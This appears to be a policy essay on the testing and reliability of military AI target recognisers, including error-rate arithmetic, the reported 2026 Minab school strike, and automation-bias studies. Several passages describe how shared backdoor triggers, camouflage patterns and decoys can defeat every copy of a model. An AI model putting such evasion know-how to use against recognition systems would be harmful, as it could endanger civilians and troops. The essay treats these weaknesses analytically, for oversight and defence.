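US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version says the testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. This covers an enemy who paints trucks or prints patches. However, the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover a recogniser on a surveillance drone or in an analyst's software.

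Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across the armed forces, not only in weapons. It builds on the Ministry of Defence's principle that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Both documents require testing, but neither sets a common pass mark, such as the largest share of tanks that a recogniser may miss under attack. The people who approve a system must decide what counts as sufficient confidence. One project could test for a year with a skilled red team and another could try two known patches in an afternoon, and both could report that they had tested against countermeasures. Any amendment made since 2024 would close this gap only if it set such figures or a method for choosing them.

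A test standard would have to specify the attacker's resources as well as the required score. For example, it might require a recogniser to miss fewer than 20% of tanks in daylight after a red team has had access to the recogniser's software and two weeks to prepare. If the true miss rate were 20%, the chance of 14 detections in a row would be $0.8^{14}\approx 4.4\%$, so 14 independent trials without a miss would be reasonable evidence that the recogniser meets the standard. Showing a miss rate below 5% in the same way would take 59 trials.

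The result would apply only to the version tested. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates, and each retraining on new camouflage could count as such a change. An army that updates its drones every three weeks would have to repeat the flights after each update or accept a much smaller test.

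## How far can an army rely on these systems in a conflict?

Testing measures the miss rate and false-alarm rate of one version of a recogniser. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how rare the real targets are, how the enemy responds and how the army uses the detections. Software that helps an analyst decide where to look may be far too unreliable to choose a weapon's targets.

### What error rates mean among 10,000 vehicles

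Suppose a recogniser watches a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones:

$$0.90\times 100=90\ \text{true alerts},\qquad 0.02\times 9{,}900=198\ \text{false alerts}$$

Only 31% of the alerts are correct, even though the recall and false-alarm rate both sound good. Perfect recall would raise that share to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

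Then the enemy covers its vehicles with nets, which cuts recall to 50%, and sets out 100 decoys. The recogniser flags 90% of the decoys:

$$0.50\times 100=50\ \text{true alerts},\qquad 198+0.90\times 100=288\ \text{false alerts}$$

The recogniser now misses 40 of the 90 vehicles it used to find, and only 15% of its alerts are correct. The total number of alerts has still risen by about a sixth, so a commander who follows only the total might conclude that the enemy has brought up reinforcements.

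The recogniser is still useful to an analyst, who could check all 338 alerts in under six hours at a minute each. Checking all 10,000 vehicles at that pace would take about a week of round-the-clock work. But an army that sent an attack drone at every alert would waste 90 drones on decoys and attack 198 civilian vehicles. Raising the confidence threshold would spare some of the civilian vehicles, but it would probably remove few decoys, because a good decoy scores about as high as a real tank.

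### Ten drones with one model

Sending more drones can make up for misses if the drones' errors are independent. If each drone misses a target 30% of the time, the chance that ten drones all miss it would then be $0.3^{10}$, or about one in 170,000.

Drones that run the same model don't fail independently, though. Let $q$ be the share of targets that defeat every copy of the model, perhaps because of a paint scheme or a backdoor trigger, and let $m$ be each drone's miss rate on the remaining targets:

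$$\Pr(\text{all ten miss})=q+(1-q)\,m^{10}$$

Suppose a shared weakness makes all ten drones miss the same 10% of targets ($q$), and each drone independently misses 22% of the rest ($m$). Each drone then misses about 30% of targets, and all ten miss the same target about 10% of the time. If the shared weakness causes every miss and each drone's miss rate stays at 30%, all ten miss together 30% of the time.

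Flying one drone past each target wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the miss rate is 30% in all of them. The army would have to fly several drones past the same vehicle and record whether they fail together. Even that wouldn't reveal a backdoor if the trigger never appeared in the test. In a war, an enemy who knew a pattern that worked could put it on every vehicle, which would push $q$ towards 100%.

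Using two models reduces the chance that every drone misses. If five of the ten drones run a different model that the pattern doesn't affect, the chance that all ten miss is at most $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, as long as those five fail independently. But two companies that train on the same Ukrainian archive, or fine-tune the same public network, may produce models with the same blind spot. RAND's 2022 report on adversarial attacks recommends combining different types of sensor, sampling rates and image resolutions, which would probably do more to make failures independent than adding a second supplier.

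### The school at Minab

People who rely on the same wrong record can also all make the same mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, the press reported preliminary findings that the missile was a Tomahawk and that outdated targeting information was to blame, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

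The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, satellite images showed a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. An intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

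The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database, which dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder also reports, citing the New York Times, that the imagery was seven years old. The Los Angeles Times report may draw on Bloomberg's work, so it may not independently confirm Bloomberg's account of the analyst's note.

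The pace of the campaign left little time to find the mistake. Negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's sources.

Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike differ. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's April figure of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, gave a figure of 168 in July in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school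 massacre* (2026). Reports also differ on the figure given by the United Nations' fact-finding mission. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes 157 to the mission, but according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, the mission's September report cites the prosecutor's 156.

The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March, and in July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials said the main investigation was nearly complete. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November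 elections, but a Pentagon official said the work was continuing. About nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not announced its findings, according to the partisan news agency ABNA, which summarised a Newsweek analysis in *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* Most of what the public knows about the American findings therefore comes from unnamed officials.

Minab was a failure of data integrity in the broad sense, because an outdated entry in a target database stayed in use. It wasn't data poisoning, since the entry wasn't a training example and no published account suggests that anyone tampered with it. No published account describes a detector labelling the school as a barracks, either. A hash or digital signature would not have helped, because those reveal changes to a record, and this one was wrong because nobody had updated it.

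### What part did AI play?

Bloomberg's sources say over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' summary, and some military personnel expected the software to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence.

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed people rather than AI in Semafor's March report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). According to the report, the compound had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

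Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. According to Bloomberg, the company later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts are partly compatible. If people put the compound on a list and Maven drew on that list, the software could have recommended a target that humans had chosen years before. The more serious disagreement is about who was supposed to check for outdated records. If some staff expected Maven to do it and its maker never intended it to, each side may have left the check to the other. Palantir's later additions suggest that the check was missing and that software can attempt it, but they don't show that it would have worked on this site.

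Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. His argument is plausible, but nobody has published a test of such software on the Minab images, and Maven's published accuracy figures give no reason to assume the software would have succeeded.

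Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model included in Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account links Claude specifically to the school.

General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may have had no reason, or no time, to doubt the record.

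### Can human review catch the mistakes?

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all helped review the Minab target, and confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. If five reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of spotting a wrong target, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. When all five start from the same record, the extra reviewers add much less protection.

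Experiments show that people also rely too much on automated advice, both when it misses something and when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked without it. The students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted the advice.

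Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) used a task much closer to military recognition in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. Students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also made students rely more on aids that didn't warrant it.

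A drone operator who sees a detector label a tree trunk "tank" may stop using it, even if it finds tanks he overlooks. Cheap decoys could do lasting damage this way, as well as wasting weapons. Warning operators about a detector's faults may keep them using it, but it doesn't ensure they know when to doubt it.

How much people know about AI also affects how far they trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short course might make operators overconfident, but Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

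Soldiers may behave differently from the students and members of the public in these tasks, who had nothing at stake, though the record of the Patriot air-defence system isn't encouraging. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

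Rare errors are especially hard to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did, largely because they stopped searching sooner. A reviewer looking for one school among 1,000 mostly genuine military sites has an even rarer item to find and less reason to keep looking.

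Time pressure makes this worse. According to a Georgetown University report cited in *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), AI helped 20 fire-support staff in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps do work that had taken significantly more people in the Iraq War. If 20 people had three days to review 1,000 targets and each worked 12 hours a day, they would have 43 minutes of staff time per target, or less than nine minutes for each of five stages of review. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 in the same working hours would have about two minutes for each. These figures only illustrate the pressure, because the actual staffing for the Iran campaign isn't public.

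American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month of the Iran war, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on military AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, warns that such tools can speed up existing errors if nobody properly reviews their output.

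Human review works best when the reviewer can consult something that the software didn't use. Pfaff notes that a person can check a classifier's "tank" label against the sensor data, which is simple in concept but often difficult in practice. Nobody can check in advance whether an AI-generated plan will succeed. Human review therefore suits a recogniser better than the planning functions around it, if the picture is recent. But in the example with nets and decoys, a reviewer could reject all 288 false alerts and still never see the 50 vehicles that the recogniser missed.

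In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates the target, and to require careful human review at every stage. Clear accountability should give reviewers more reason to object, but extra stages of review will achieve little if each reviewer spends nine minutes reading the same database entry.

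### Malfunction or attack?

When a recogniser fails during a crisis, the government using it must also judge whether a rival caused the failure. RAND's 2026 study for the British Foreign Office examined this problem through five scenarios. It found that miscalculation and mistrust can arise because it is hard to tell a normal malfunction from a deliberate attack, and hard to identify the attacker.

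A simple example shows how suspicion can change the conclusion without any new evidence. Suppose a surveillance system suddenly stops finding a rival's missile launchers. Ordinary faults cause this on 1% of days, and the government believes that sabotage would cause it on 0.1% of days. The chance that this failure is sabotage is then

$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.1\%+1\%}\approx 9\%$$

In a tense week, the same officials may think sabotage is ten times as likely. The estimate then rises to 50%, even though the screen looks the same.

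RAND also warns that conventional and nuclear forces can share command and communication systems, so an attack on the conventional side might accidentally affect the nuclear one. It recommends that governments treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem, investigate serious incidents, set clear red lines and keep communicating with their adversaries. These findings come from scenarios, so they show how a crisis could go wrong but not how likely that is.

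Dominika Kunertova, in a report for the Atlantic Council, is less worried about the technology and treats its weaknesses as familiar cyber risks with larger consequences. The comparison largely holds. Sabotage and camouflage are old, and a computer virus can disable thousands of identical machines, much as one flaw can defeat every drone running the same model.

Kunertova drew on interviews with experts and a closed workshop in Washington. The experts considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power the least vulnerable. They expected adversaries to blind sensors, confuse algorithms with misinformation, damage undersea cables and spy on suppliers' laboratories. They didn't list poisoned training data, although the report describes it as a possible attack. This is expert opinion, not a count of incidents, but it is consistent with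 the lack of confirmed poisoning cases.

Kunertova agrees with RAND that complex AI makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure. She doesn't think that using AI in an attack by itself makes nuclear war more likely, because governments respond to the choice of target, the damage and the casualties. These positions are compatible because a government that responds mainly to casualties can still misjudge who caused them.

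One set of experiments gives some support to the calmer view. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games, run in early 2023, that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players all had at least ten years of national security experience, and the variation had no observable effect on their strategy. However, the games did not test how players would react if their own system failed for unknown reasons.

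Governments could also agree in advance on how to handle accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on incidents with AI-enabled systems, based partly on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. This would give a government a way to ask questions before retaliating, though it wouldn't help anyone diagnose a failed model.

### When a model comes under suspicion

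Hershkovitz's advice to assume that some training data is already poisoned makes sense only if an army has a fallback when it doubts a model. Reinstalling the previous version of the model is the quickest option. It helps if the latest update caused the problem, but not if every version started from the same compromised pretrained network. A model from another source, preferably one that uses a different sensor, gives better protection.

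People are the most obvious alternative, but an army may no longer have enough of them. A staff of 20 that depends on software can't do the work of a much larger one when the software is switched off. Skills also fade. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a military career over two decades and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain rehearsed secondary systems for transmitting information, without copying every existing procedure. The same principle applies to recognition, because analysts who regularly search some images without software will be better prepared to do so in an emergency and may also find vehicles the recogniser has missed.

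An army can sometimes restrict a suspect recogniser instead of switching it off. It could stop drones from searching alone but still let them steer towards a target that an operator has chosen. It could also keep using the detector to sort images but require confirmation from another sensor before a strike. Commanders need to settle these steps, and who may order them, before a crisis, because nobody will want to be responsible for turning off the drones in the middle of an offensive.

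An enemy could also exploit the fallback by spreading a convincing rumour of a backdoor, which might persuade an army to abandon a recogniser that works well. RAND similarly found that even a perceived vulnerability can undermine the credibility of a country's defence. Records of the recogniser's normal failure rate would help the army resist such a rumour, though they couldn't rule out a backdoor.

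### Which uses can tolerate these errors?

The answer depends mostly on what a false alert leads to and whether anyone can correct it in time.

| Use | Result of a false alert | Result of a miss | Tolerance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images for analysts | Wasted minutes | A vehicle overlooked, unless someone searches unaided | High |
| Finding attack drones for interceptors | A wasted interceptor, or a hit on a friendly aircraft | A drone gets through | Moderate, in airspace without friendly aircraft |
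| Steering onto a target that an operator chose | A hit on something nearby | A lost drone | Moderate, away from civilians |
| Searching alone where there are no civilians | A wasted drone, or a hit on friendly troops | The target survives | Limited |
| Searching alone on a road that civilians use | Dead civilians | The target survives | Very low |
| Proposing fixed targets in a fast campaign | A strike on the wrong building | A target left off the list | Very low without an independent check |
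| Supplying warnings for nuclear decisions | Possible escalation | A late warning | Almost none |

These ratings are judgements, and the risk of each use depends partly on how an army carries it out. Sorting images becomes riskier if analysts stop looking at anything the software hasn't marked. Searching a road with a drone becomes less dangerous if an operator checks a live picture before the drone attacks, although jamming the radio link can prevent that check just when it is needed.

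Misses can also do more harm than the table shows. Another drone may find a single tank that one recogniser overlooks, but if one pattern hides a whole column from every drone, a commander may send troops down a road that appears empty. An army that treats a lack of detections as proof that an area is clear needs much stronger evidence of the recogniser's reliability than one that uses it only to find additional targets.

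Staff have more time to check a fixed building than a moving truck. Before a war begins, they can take a new satellite picture, search public maps and ask whether anything has changed. The Minab strike killed about 120 children because nobody ran those checks on the target record.

An ordinary object recogniser can influence nuclear decisions, which leave the least room for error, even if nobody planned for it to. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that computer vision models such as those in Project Maven can amplify other inputs that shape these decisions. A false report that missile launchers have left their base might matter little in a quiet month, but it could matter a great deal if it seemed to confirm an ambiguous radar warning.
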